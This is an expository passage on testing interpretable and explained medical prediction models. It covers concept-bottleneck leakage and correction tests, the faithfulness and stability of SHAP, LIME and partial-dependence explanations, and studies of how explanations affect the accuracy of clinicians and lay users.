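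For the scan model, radiologists could outline the fluid on a few hundred X-rays. The developer would blur the outlined area, then an area of the same size elsewhere in the lung. The same test is also useful for the red box in AsymMirai, the simplified breast cancer model, because the features at one location in a deep network can depend on distant parts of the image. If blurring the tissue inside the box barely changes the risk score, radiologists shouldn't treat the box as the reason for the prediction.

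### Retraining on shuffled concept labels

Another test checks whether the model needs correct concept labels to predict the outcome well. The developer randomly reassigns each training image's whole list of concept labels to another image and leaves the outcomes unchanged. An image labeled "fluid around the lung" may then show no fluid, and any match is due to chance. The developer retrains the model with the same settings and measures how well it predicts the outcome.

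A strict bottleneck with separately trained parts should do little better than always guessing the most common outcome, because its concept scores no longer contain useful information. If a jointly trained model's accuracy falls only from 85% to 83%, a model of that design can evidently predict well without meaningful concepts, so the original model's accuracy is no evidence that it used them.

A large fall is less conclusive because random labels push every score towards the same average value, which can remove leakage that real labels would have allowed. The test also requires a new model, so it shows what the design and training method allow. Only the other tests apply to the model the hospital plans to use.

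When all images of a class share the same concept labels, the developer has to shuffle those labels among individual images rather than between classes. If every sparrow photograph received the gull labels, a network that recognised sparrows could still learn them easily, and its concept and species accuracy could both stay high.

### A leakage score and what it found across models

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, compared six kinds of concept bottleneck on three collections of images. They measured leakage with an existing formula, the concept-to-label leakage score. For concept i it is

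CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; Y) − I(cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y)),

where ĉᵢ is the model's score, cᵢ the true label and Y the outcome. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome, and I measures how much of that uncertainty disappears once the score or label is known. The result for a model is the average over its concepts. A positive value means that the model's score predicts the outcome better than the concept itself does.

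In the air pocket example, all 200 patients have a clouded patch, so the true label doesn't help predict which of them need urgent treatment, and I(cᵢ; Y) is zero. The scores of 0.92 and 0.88 reduce the uncertainty from 0.69 to 0.41, the two log losses calculated earlier. The leakage score is therefore (0.69 − 0.41) / 0.69, or about 0.40.

Three of the six models were "hard", meaning they passed on only yes-or-no concept values, and these had almost no leakage on any collection. The three "soft" models, which passed on continuous values, leaked more. Rounding 0.92 and 0.88 to "yes" removes the difference between them and the accuracy gained from that difference.

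| Collection | Hard models | Soft models | Opaque network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a classifier given the true concepts reached about 12% accuracy. The soft models were six times as accurate and detected 98% to 99% of the concepts correctly. Most of their accuracy must have come from information that the concepts don't contain, which makes this a clearer case of leakage than CUB.

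The low leakage scores on CUB don't rule out leakage. The formula compares each concept score with its training label, and class-level labels already contain information about the species. A concept score that matches such a label perfectly counts as having no leakage, even if it responds to the bird's head when the concept is about its tail. The formula is also applied to one concept at a time, so it can miss information that appears only when concept scores are combined.

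Alshami and colleagues found weak grounding in all six models. They tested the models on edited pictures of birds in which one feature replaced another. The models detected the new feature in only 28% to 34% of pictures and correctly reported the old one as absent in 50% to 61%. In a second test, the researchers mapped which pixels influenced each concept score and calculated what share of the influence fell on the correct part. On CUB, the share was 26% to 40% with one mapping method and 53% to 68% with another, and the best-scoring model often depended on the method. On the other two collections, the share stayed below 25% with every method, though the parts there are often small, so even a fairly accurate map could score badly. The edited pictures are stronger evidence because that test doesn't depend on the choice of mapping method.

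### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that most real lists of concepts are incomplete, because nobody can name everything that matters in advance or afford to label it. A model restricted to such a list can't be accurate. On PartImageNet, for example, a model with zero leakage would classify about one picture in ten correctly. Users who have to choose will usually prefer accuracy, so the developer should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it.

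Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. In a model with an unnamed channel Z beside its concept scores, they are roughly:

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; Z | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The channel supplies everything in the image X that bears on the outcome and that the true concepts C leave out.
- **Localisation:** I(Y; Ĉᵢ | Z, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). What a concept adds to the other concepts stays in its own score Ĉᵢ, which is the value a user changes when correcting it. (The subscript −i means all concepts except i.)

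To encourage this, the developer adds a term to the training loss that measures the model's error in predicting the outcome when every named concept is set to its true value.

The main experiment used only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. A leaky model with those concepts and 500 unnamed values identified 73.3% of the birds, while a leak-free model identified 47.6%. The two models detected the named concepts about equally well. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each model used for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both models, nearly as many as the 4.5 shared by two leak-free models trained from different random starting points. Without the added term, the overlap was only 2.0. By the usual measures, the leaky model was no less interpretable than the leak-free one.

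This is a strong argument against rejecting every model that leaks, and Saralajew and colleagues accept it. They want developers to identify the source of the extra accuracy before crediting it to the concepts. The comparison of weights is less convincing, because five large weights can match while 500 smaller ones together contribute more. The 26-point gain in accuracy can hardly have come from the 22 named concepts, so for many birds the displayed concepts must be only a minor reason for the prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a leak-free model with the same short list explains no more and predicts worse.

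A doctor who wants to catch a faulty reading could accept a model with an unnamed channel, provided the screen shows how much of the prediction came from that channel. A lender would have more trouble, because Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and an unnamed value can't be one of them.

### Correcting concepts by hand

If leakage is benign, correcting a wrong concept should improve the prediction, or at least not harm it. To test this, the developer collects cases in which the model got some concepts wrong, has people correct them one at a time, and records the error in the predicted outcome after each correction. The error after only some of the corrections matters because a doctor will rarely check every concept.

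Some leaky models fail this test. In experiments by Espinosa Zarlenga, several, including one with a large unnamed channel, hardly improved when they received correct concepts until their training included the extra term.

That term is not enough, because the two conditions don't guarantee that corrections help. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proves this with examples in which localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly, but correcting a concept can still increase the expected error by an arbitrarily large amount.

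This happens because the unnamed channel stays fixed when the user changes the score. Suppose the scan model adds 4 points for a clouded patch and often mistakes dressings for patches. During training, the unnamed channel could learn to subtract 4 points whenever a dressing is present. For one patient, the two errors cancel, leaving a total of 0 and a predicted risk of 50%, which is about right. A doctor then notices the dressing and correctly sets the patch score to 0. The channel still subtracts 4 points, so the predicted risk falls to 2%.

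Verghese and colleagues measured how often corrections do harm on CUB, using 80 lists of 50 concepts and 512 random orders of correction. With the training term proposed by Espinosa Zarlenga, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average error slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders, the average error was at some point higher than before the first correction. They then added a second term that penalises the model whenever one more correct concept increases its error. This reduced the share of such orders to 51.4% and the average size of the worst harm by 93%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%.

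Half of the orders still included a harmful stage, though the remaining harm was very small on average. An average over many birds can also hide large errors in individual cases, like the patient with the dressing. Harm was more common when the list of concepts left out more of what mattered, so a hospital with a short list has more reason to run the test. The test should also use the corrections that doctors actually make, since doctors choose scores that look wrong rather than picking at random.

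Other results on corrections look much better. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) presents a hard model in which correcting one concept also updates related ones. After five corrections on CUB, it identified 96.9% of the birds, compared with 87.5% for an earlier model that links concepts differently and 76.8% for a standard hard bottleneck. Before corrections, the three models were within about five percentage points of each other.

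Those figures probably overstate the gains a person could achieve by making corrections from the photographs alone, because the "true" values came from class-level labels. Even when a bird's legs are hidden, the simulated user can correct their colour, which gives the model information about the species it is supposed to identify.

A model can also respond well to corrections when its concept scores are poorly grounded, because the user's value replaces the score. The correction test shows how the model uses a value someone supplies, so the hospital needs the occlusion test as well to check what the network was responding to when it produced the score. For the correction test, it can compare how many predictions went from right to wrong after a doctor's correction with how many went from wrong to right. If doctors' valid corrections do more harm than good, the hospital shouldn't let them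 edit the scores.

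## Testing explanations of a model left unchanged

The hospital can also keep its opaque model and use a separate calculation to explain it. There is then no accuracy gap to test, but the hospital has to test whether the explanations accurately describe the model.

### What the methods produce

A partial dependence plot shows how the model's average prediction changes with one feature. To draw one for age, the developer sets every patient's age to 40, leaves the rest of each record alone, runs the model on the altered records and averages the predictions. Repeating this for other ages gives a curve.

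SHAP divides the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction among the features. Suppose a model uses only blood pressure and age, predicts 8% on average, and predicts 31% for one patient. If the software keeps the patient's blood pressure and fills in ages from other patients' records, the average prediction is 20%. If it keeps the age and fills in blood pressures, the average is 12%. Blood pressure adds 12 points when it comes first (8% to 20%) and 19 when it comes second (12% to 31%), so SHAP gives it the average, 15.5. Age gets the average of 4 and 11, or 7.5. Together they make up the 23 points between 8% and 31%. With 30 features there are about a billion combinations of kept and filled-in features, so general-purpose versions of SHAP sample them, though an exact version exists for decision trees.

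The developer can convert the slopes of LIME's local linear model into contributions. If risk rises by 0.2 points per year of age and the patient is 20 years older than average, age contributes 4 points.

A surrogate is a readable model trained on the opaque model's predictions, like those in the benchmark with 90 data sets. Here the surrogate only describes how the opaque model behaves across all patients, and doctors don't use its predictions.

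### Right prediction, wrong reason

Rudin argues that an explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that people who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them. Suppose the ward's model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as high risk, and a surrogate tree flags 60 of those and 10 others. They agree on 950 patients, or 95%, but 890 of those are patients neither one flagged. For 40 of the 100 patients the ward's model flagged, the tree gives reasons for a low risk.

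The hospital can find those 40 patients by running both models, so this problem is more manageable than Rudin suggests. It is harder to notice when a surrogate matches the original model's prediction for a different reason. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a surrogate could use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS never used it. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

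SHAP's contributions always add up to the prediction, but that doesn't prove they are right. The model didn't compute its prediction by adding them, as an additive model does with its points. The software could swap the two contributions in the example, giving 15.5 points to age and 7.5 to blood pressure, and the total would still be 31%. Selbæk and Hammer warn that any test based only on these totals would give a completely fabricated set of contributions the same score.

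### Different reasons for the same prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four data sets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods tended to rank the seven features in opposite orders for at least some defendants. The researchers also asked practitioners how they resolved such conflicts. In 86% of the answers, practitioners either described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know.

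Two methods can disagree without either having miscalculated. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every such method depends on assumptions, such as what to compare the patient with. SHAP, for instance, has two main versions. One fills in missing features from all patients, and the other only from patients who resemble this one on the known features. The two are sure to agree only when the features are independent. If the model uses systolic blood pressure and ignores diastolic, the first version gives diastolic pressure no credit, but the second may give it some because diastolic pressure helps to predict systolic. A developer looking for faults in the model needs the first version.

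Even the same version of an explanation method can give different reasons for the same prediction when the developer runs it twice. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained each prediction five times, each time with a new sample of 100 background records, which are used to fill in missing features. For a neural network on a credit data set of 45,000 people, the top feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between runs. On two data sets with fewer than 1,000 people, the feature that usually ranked first did so about 96% of the time. Explanations sometimes varied even for confident predictions.

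Replacing the random background sample with a few typical records made results much more similar between runs. But the top three features then often differed from those calculated with the full training data, so stability alone is weak evidence for an explanation. LIME also varies between runs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured that variation on 120 cases and found that some apparent effects on LIME's output were no larger than the variation between runs.

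Agreement between explanation methods does not show that a reason is correct. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes how developers can control the amount of disagreement during training. A hospital that trained its model this way would also have modified it.

### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

In September 2026, Selbæk and Hammer proposed testing an explanation by trying to rebuild the model's predictions from it, which doesn't require different methods to agree. If the explanation describes how the model uses its features, a developer should be able to do this.

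The test needs one curve per feature. Partial dependence already provides these. So does ALE (accumulated local effects), which adds up the small changes in prediction as a feature moves through narrow ranges, using only patients already in each range. For SHAP and LIME, the developer sorts the training patients into about 20 groups by a feature's value and averages its contributions within each group. For a new patient x, the rebuilt prediction is

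g(x) = a + Σⱼ cⱼ(xⱼ),

where cⱼ is the curve for feature j and a is a constant that sets the average level. The developer fits nothing else, so a good score can't come from a clever learning algorithm that repairs a bad explanation. The score is R², the share of the variation in the opaque model's predictions that g reproduces on unseen data.

Selbæk and Hammer used 13 real data sets and nine synthetic designs. They explained random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. The following results are averages over the real data.

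| Method | R² | R² after shuffling each curve's values | R² with one fitted weight per curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.80 | −0.42 | 0.82 |
| ALE | 0.71 | −0.74 | 0.81 |
| Partial dependence | 0.70 | −0.65 | 0.81 |
| LIME | 0.54 | −0.22 | 0.76 |

An R² below zero means the predictions are worse than predicting the average for everyone, so the test clearly detects a ruined explanation. LIME scores low partly because its standard settings shrink the slopes and make the curves too flat. Fitting one weight per curve recovers much of the lost score.

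### Why dependence between features decides the ranking

SHAP's lead depends on the data. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive description of the model. SHAP was slightly worse than partial dependence on all five synthetic designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average. On the real data sets, where features are related, SHAP beat partial dependence on 12 of 13, by an average of 0.096.

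An invented example shows how this can happen. A model adds 10 points of risk when heart rate and breathing rate are both high, and nothing otherwise. On this ward the two always rise together, in 10% of patients. To draw the partial dependence curve for heart rate, the developer gives every patient a high heart rate. Only 10% of the altered records also have a high breathing rate, so the average prediction is 1 point, compared with 0 when every patient is given a normal heart rate. The other 90% combine a high heart rate with normal breathing, which never happens on this ward. Adding the two centred curves to the model's average prediction of 1 point gives the sick patients a rebuilt score of 2.8 points instead of 10. SHAP starts from the sick patients' actual prediction and splits the 9 points above average equally, so each feature gets 4.5 and the rebuilt score is exactly 10.

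The averaging step used for SHAP and LIME could alone have created this advantage. To check, Selbæk and Hammer applied the same averaging to the model's predictions, without any explanations. With fitted weights, this control reached an R² of 0.78, lower than the values for SHAP, ALE and partial dependence.

The hospital can also use the fitted weights as an easy check for possible dependence between features. For partial dependence, the weights hardly improved R² when features were independent, but at a correlation of 0.85 they improved it by 4% to 59%, depending on the model. The averages in the table probably understate how badly partial dependence can fail, because the researchers excluded one real data set on which its failure for one model would have dominated the results.

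### Quality scores that prefer a damaged explanation

Developers often judge explanations by other scores. To test these, Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations by adding noise as large as the curve's variation or by shuffling its values. They counted how often each score ranked the intact explanation above the damaged one, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

| Score | What it measures | Intact above noisy | Intact above shuffled |
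|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether predictions change as the contributions imply when features are replaced | 99% | 100% |
| Rebuilt predictor | Whether the explanation reproduces unseen predictions | 96% | 100% |
| Max-sensitivity | How much the explanation changes after a slight change in the input | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | Errors in the changes implied for small random shifts in the input | 89% | 35% |
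| Sparseness | How far the contributions are concentrated on a few features | 36% | 29% |
| Complexity | How widely the contributions are spread | 33% | 28% |

The damaged version usually got better scores for sparseness and complexity. Noise inflates some features at random, so the explanation seems to focus on a few clear reasons. Doctors need short explanations, but a developer who chose a method by these two scores could easily pick a worse one. The rebuilt predictor did not differ significantly from faithfulness correlation, an older score. The researchers also note that they damaged curves, which may suit a test built on curves.

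### How much the hospital gives up by keeping the opaque model

On the data sets with yes-or-no outcomes, the opaque models had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model fitted directly to the outcomes and 0.895 for the predictor rebuilt from SHAP. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that it works well to keep the opaque model and explain it, because the user keeps the extra accuracy and loses little of what an interpretable model would have shown. They grant that this doesn't settle the argument with Rudin, which also concerns people's ability to contest decisions.

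The gap of 0.017 is a rough guide at best. It might be smaller with a stronger readable model, since the additive model had no feature pairs. Comparing against only the best opaque model might make the gap larger, because 0.917 is an average over four kinds of opaque model.

A more serious problem is that the rebuilt predictor falls 0.022 short of the opaque models. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the opaque models' remaining advantage over the additive model to combinations of features. The hospital would keep the opaque model for those combinations, but the displayed reasons would leave them out.

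The averages also don't show how large the errors are for individual patients. If the model's predicted risks have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an R² of 0.80 means the rebuilt predictions are typically off by 20 × √0.2, or about 9 points. A doctor who learned the general pattern from SHAP could easily misjudge how the model would classify a patient near the 10% threshold.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove a stricter limit. They consider all the models that could have made a given prediction and ask whether the explanation narrows down how the model might treat other patients. SHAP doesn't narrow this down if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. For almost any finite set of other patients, and any way of treating them, some tree treats them that way while giving this patient the same prediction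 and the same SHAP values. This remains true even if the recipient gets more explanations or the provider is honest. SHAP becomes informative if the recipient knows that the tree is shallow.

The same limit applies to most counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have got the loan with €5,000 more income". These are reliably informative about complex models only if the change is guaranteed to be the smallest that would alter the model's decision, and the usual search methods don't guarantee that.

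This result concerns what someone can conclude with certainty without running the model. Real models are seldom so erratic, and an R² of 0.80 on unseen data shows that SHAP's general pattern often holds. Unlike a rejected loan applicant, the hospital can run its model to check. Günther and colleagues still consider the explanations useful for debugging.

### When the provider can choose the explanation

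The hospital's developers and doctors both want to find the model's mistakes, but a lender explaining a refusal may prefer a reason that the applicant can't contest. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, show how much choice such a lender has in which explanation to give. Four methods gave clearly different explanations of one prediction about one person's income. On a credit data set, each person had more than 100 possible counterfactual explanations. Two models that agreed on 94% of predictions could give different SHAP explanations even for a person on whom they agreed.

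The choice of background records may be the easiest to abuse. Suppose a model penalises applicants from one postcode. If the lender draws its background records only from that postcode, the postcode never changes when SHAP fills in missing features, so SHAP gives it a contribution of zero. The calculation is correct, but the lender would hardly have met its legal duty to give the principal reasons for its decision.

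Bordt and colleagues advise an outside examiner to ignore the provider's explanations and test the model directly. This is good advice for detecting discrimination, but such tests don't give an individual applicant a reason for the decision.

Examiners who can only collect other people's decisions and explanations are in a much weaker position. To check a local explanation, they need several people to whom it applies. If it covers a tenth of the applicants on each of ten independent features, it applies to one applicant in ten billion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) that the number of cases needed can be enormous for this reason, though their analysis doesn't cover SHAP. Yadav finds in *XAudit* (2022) that explanations reduce the number of cases needed on average when auditors can choose which cases to submit, but that analysis covers only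 linear models and decision trees. A regulator should therefore ask to run the model.

### Minimum checks

Before showing post-hoc explanations to doctors, the hospital should do at least the following, with limits set in advance:

1. Record the method, its version and settings, and the background records before looking at any explanations. Sarpong and Commey provide a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices.
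2. Run the software on a simple model whose correct explanation is known. Selbæk and Hammer found that the obvious way to read LIME's coefficients from its standard software, when predicting quantities, reversed every sign.
3. Explain the same patients at least five times with new background samples, and count how often the top reason changes. A larger sample may help.
4. Rebuild the predictions for held-out patients. Besides R², examine the largest errors, the patients near the decision threshold and the subgroups that matter most.
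5. For a random sample of patients, change the top-ranked feature to another plausible value and rerun the model. The prediction should move in the expected direction, and further than when a low-ranked feature changes. If either of two features could keep the risk high alone, change both.
6. Let someone independent of the developers run the model on cases of their own choosing.

If the top reasons keep changing, or if altering them barely affects the predictions, doctors should see only the predicted risk, though developers can still use the explanations to look for faults.

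## Measuring how well people decide with each model

An explanation can describe a model faithfully without improving doctors' decisions. Doctors decide whether to act on each prediction, so the hospital needs to know how often they make the right decision when using the model.

### Joint accuracy

For a yes-or-no decision, this depends on three numbers. Let a be the model's accuracy, h the share of its correct outputs that people wrongly overrule, and c the share of its errors that they catch. Then

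joint accuracy = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)c.

Suppose the opaque model is right for 90% of patients. Doctors overrule 2% of its correct outputs and catch only 10% of its errors, because they have little to check the outputs against. Joint accuracy is 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.10, or 89.2%. The modified model is right for 88% of patients, and doctors still overrule 2% of its correct outputs, but its reasons help them catch 30% of its errors. Joint accuracy is then 0.88 × 0.98 + 0.12 × 0.30, or 89.8%. The less accurate model leads to slightly better decisions, and would do so as long as doctors caught more than about 25% of its errors.

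The result is sensitive to how often doctors overrule correct outputs, because correct outputs are much more common than errors. Overruling one more percentage point of the correct outputs lowers joint accuracy by 0.88 points, while catching one more percentage point of the errors raises it by only 0.12. If the reasons also led doctors to overrule 3% of correct outputs instead of 2%, joint accuracy would fall to 89.0%, and doctors would do better with the opaque model. In this example, the opaque model alone is 90% accurate, which is better than either team, so the hospital should always compare joint accuracy with what each model achieves alone.

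When there are several possible diagnoses, a doctor who overrules a wrong one may choose another wrong one, so c should count only the errors that the doctor replaces with the right diagnosis. Like any accuracy figure, the formula weights missed emergencies and false alarms equally, so the hospital should calculate it separately for patients who deteriorated and patients who didn't.

### When explanations only make people agree more

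People who see an explanation may follow the model's advice more often, whether it is right or wrong. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance, and it can increase even when joint accuracy rises.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Everyone saw advice from a language model that was correct for 75% of the cars. Some also saw a written explanation, the model's separate assessments from the photographs and from the specifications, or both.

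| Display | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice overruled | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| With separate assessments | 72.1% | 36.4% | 63.1% |
| With explanation | 71.9% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

Joint accuracy rose by 5 points from the first row to the last, although people caught fewer errors. They agreed with the model more often, which raises accuracy when the model is usually right, even if people get no better at telling good advice from bad. They followed correct advice 11.6 points more often than wrong advice in the first row and 12.8 points more often in the last, which is hardly an improvement. They would have done better still by accepting all of the model's advice, since the model alone scored 75%.

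The separate assessments reduced error-catching the most. People apparently took agreement between the two assessments as a sign that the advice was right, but Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the model was equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed. A ward model that displays several reasons for the same conclusion could mislead doctors in a similar way.

Other experiments found the same pattern without the gain in accuracy. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people with the extra information seemed to follow more of both the correct and the incorrect recommendations, so accuracy stayed at about 66%. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations made people rely more on predictions mostly when the predictions were wrong. Mishra and colleagues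 also cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance but explanations did not improve it further.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review, argues that explanations rarely help a person and a model together outperform either one alone, and that they need to help people verify the model's answer. Many explanations may fail because they give people nothing they can check. A doctor can check "falling blood pressure" against the patient's chart, but has no way to check a list of feature weights.

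### A concept bottleneck with 705 users

A concept bottleneck should do well by this standard, because people can look for each named feature themselves. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two tasks. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person classified ten items, eight of which the model got right.

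The researchers compared four groups of people. The first had no help, and the second saw only the model's label. The third also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, such as a striped chest. The fourth could switch these concepts on or off and see whether the label changed.

| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
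| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

In the email task, people did significantly better with any of the three kinds of AI support than with none. In the sparrow task, they did so only with the two kinds that included concepts. But neither concept group was significantly more accurate than the label-only group in either task. A hospital needs this last comparison to decide whether reasons are worth paying for.

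The results are more encouraging for cases where the model's label was wrong, at least for emails. In those cases, people with fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (p = .047). People with no help did about as well as those with concepts, so the concepts seem to have kept people from being misled by the label without making them better at the task.

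On sparrows, the gain seems to have come from people accepting the model's correct labels more often. When the model was right, people answered correctly 85% of the time with only the label, 90% with fixed concepts and 89% with editable ones. Together with the overall figures, these results imply that when the model was wrong, people were right roughly 55%, 50% and 60% of the time, respectively. Fixed concepts thus made people more willing to follow the model, with no sign that they helped them catch more of its mistakes.

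All the AI groups used the same model, so the experiment measures the effect of showing reasons when there is no accuracy gap. We can estimate the effect of a gap by rewriting the formula as c + a(1 − h − c), where each extra point of model accuracy adds 1 − h − c points of joint accuracy. For the label-only group on sparrows, that is 0.85 − 0.55, or 0.30. An opaque model shown without reasons would have needed an accuracy of about 93%, instead of 80%, to match the 83% that people reached with editable concepts. This would justify a large loss of model accuracy, but this estimate assumes that people would have treated a better model the same way, and it rests on a four-point difference that could be due to chance.

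### The people who never touched the concepts

About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did (31 of 87 on emails and 30 of 86 on sparrows). When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, accuracy on sparrows rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than with the label only (p = .049), and accuracy on cases the model got wrong rose from 60% to 65%.

The comparison is no longer random, however, because people chose whether to use the feature. Suppose that two thirds of every group are careful and score 85%, while the others score 73%. Each group then averages 81%. If the careless people in one group never use the feature, excluding them raises that group's average to 85%, even if editing concepts has no effect. The label-only group keeps its careless members because it has no such feature to identify them by.

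Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this problem but doubt that it explains the whole result, since the same exclusion on emails produced no comparable improvement. Their point is fair, but being careful may matter more with unfamiliar birds than with emails. The safer figure for a hospital is the 83% for everyone who had the feature, because some of its doctors won't click either.

Another exclusion may have biased the comparison against the concepts. In the sparrow task, the researchers removed people who failed attention checks, including 38 from the label-only group but only 9 from the group with editable concepts. The people left in the label-only group may therefore have been more careful.

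The researchers say a concept bottleneck is more likely to help when people are unsure of the right answer, the concepts are objective and easy to recognise, and people use the interactive feature. In line with the second condition, two of the researchers independently labelled the concepts and agreed on 90% of the labels for sparrows but only 74% for emails. The two tasks differ in many ways, so the results can only suggest these conditions.

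The sparrow task was also unusually favourable. The researchers used only photographs in which every listed feature was visible, and the model classified all 59 test photographs correctly when given the correct concepts. A doctor who corrects the concepts on an X-ray may still get a wrong prediction, because the list may omit something that matters.

Wrong concepts may also lead people to reject correct predictions. In an exploratory analysis of sparrow photographs that the model had labelled correctly, people who could not edit the model's concepts seemed less likely to accept the label when more of the displayed concepts were wrong. People who could edit them showed no such tendency. The effect was small and uncertain, but it suggests that poorly grounded concepts could mislead doctors in the same way.

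### Studies with clinicians

Clinicians have more knowledge to check a model against than volunteers looking at sparrows do, so reasons might help them more. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports the most impressive result. Their network classifies recordings of brain activity by comparing them with prototype recordings, which the user can inspect. Its overall AUC was slightly higher than an opaque network's, so it did not have to make up for lower accuracy.

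Eight medical workers, none of them EEG experts, classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart. A random half of them had the model's help the first time, and the rest had it the second time. Average accuracy rose from 47% without the model to 71% with it, and all eight improved. But nobody saw the predictions without the prototypes, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the prototypes. Experts also largely agreed on these recordings, and the result might have been different with ambiguous ones.

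Another experiment did separate the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own and 87.7% accurate with the model's prediction. Adding a map of the areas that influenced the prediction raised their accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. If the EEG model worked in the same way, most of its benefit would have come from the predicted label.

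A trial published in *JAMA* in December 2023 tested whether explanations would keep clinicians from being misled by a bad model. In the trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and made diagnoses. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of them saw explanations with the predictions and 231 didn't. The explanations were heat maps marking the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used.

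Clinicians' diagnoses were right about 73% of the time without AI, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. Deliberately biased models, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. The loss was still about nine points with heat maps, even when the maps highlighted something irrelevant such as low bone density, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

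The trial is strong evidence against relying on heat maps to expose a faulty model, but weaker evidence about a modified model that lists the factors behind each prediction. With a heat map, a clinician had to recognise that the highlighted area showed bone density, realise that the model was using it as a sign of age, and conclude that the prediction was unreliable. An additive model would display "age over 80: +3 points", which a doctor might question sooner. The trial didn't test such a display, so the hospital can't assume that it would work.

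In April 2026, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reported a more positive result from a randomised experiment with 101 radiologists, who each assessed 20 cases. One group worked alone. The other three had help from GPT-4, which gave one group a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another a list of five possible diagnoses, and the third a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Compared with the group working alone, accuracy was 5.0 percentage points higher with the plain diagnosis, 2.5 points higher with the list and 12.2 points higher with step-by-step reasoning, but only the last difference was significant. Accuracy was also 7.2 points higher with step-by-step reasoning than with the plain diagnosis.

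The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find the model's errors, but in their results it reduced over-reliance only compared with the list of five, not with the plain diagnosis. When GPT-4's main diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 80% of the time with the list, about 31% with the plain diagnosis and 30% with the reasoning.

Part of the gain probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in about 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't. The reasoning had no significant effect on cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out cases in which the model's help made a larger difference. There was still a benefit from the reasoning in an analysis of all cases that adjusted for the model's correctness,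 so it remains unclear whether the reasoning helped beyond improving the advice.

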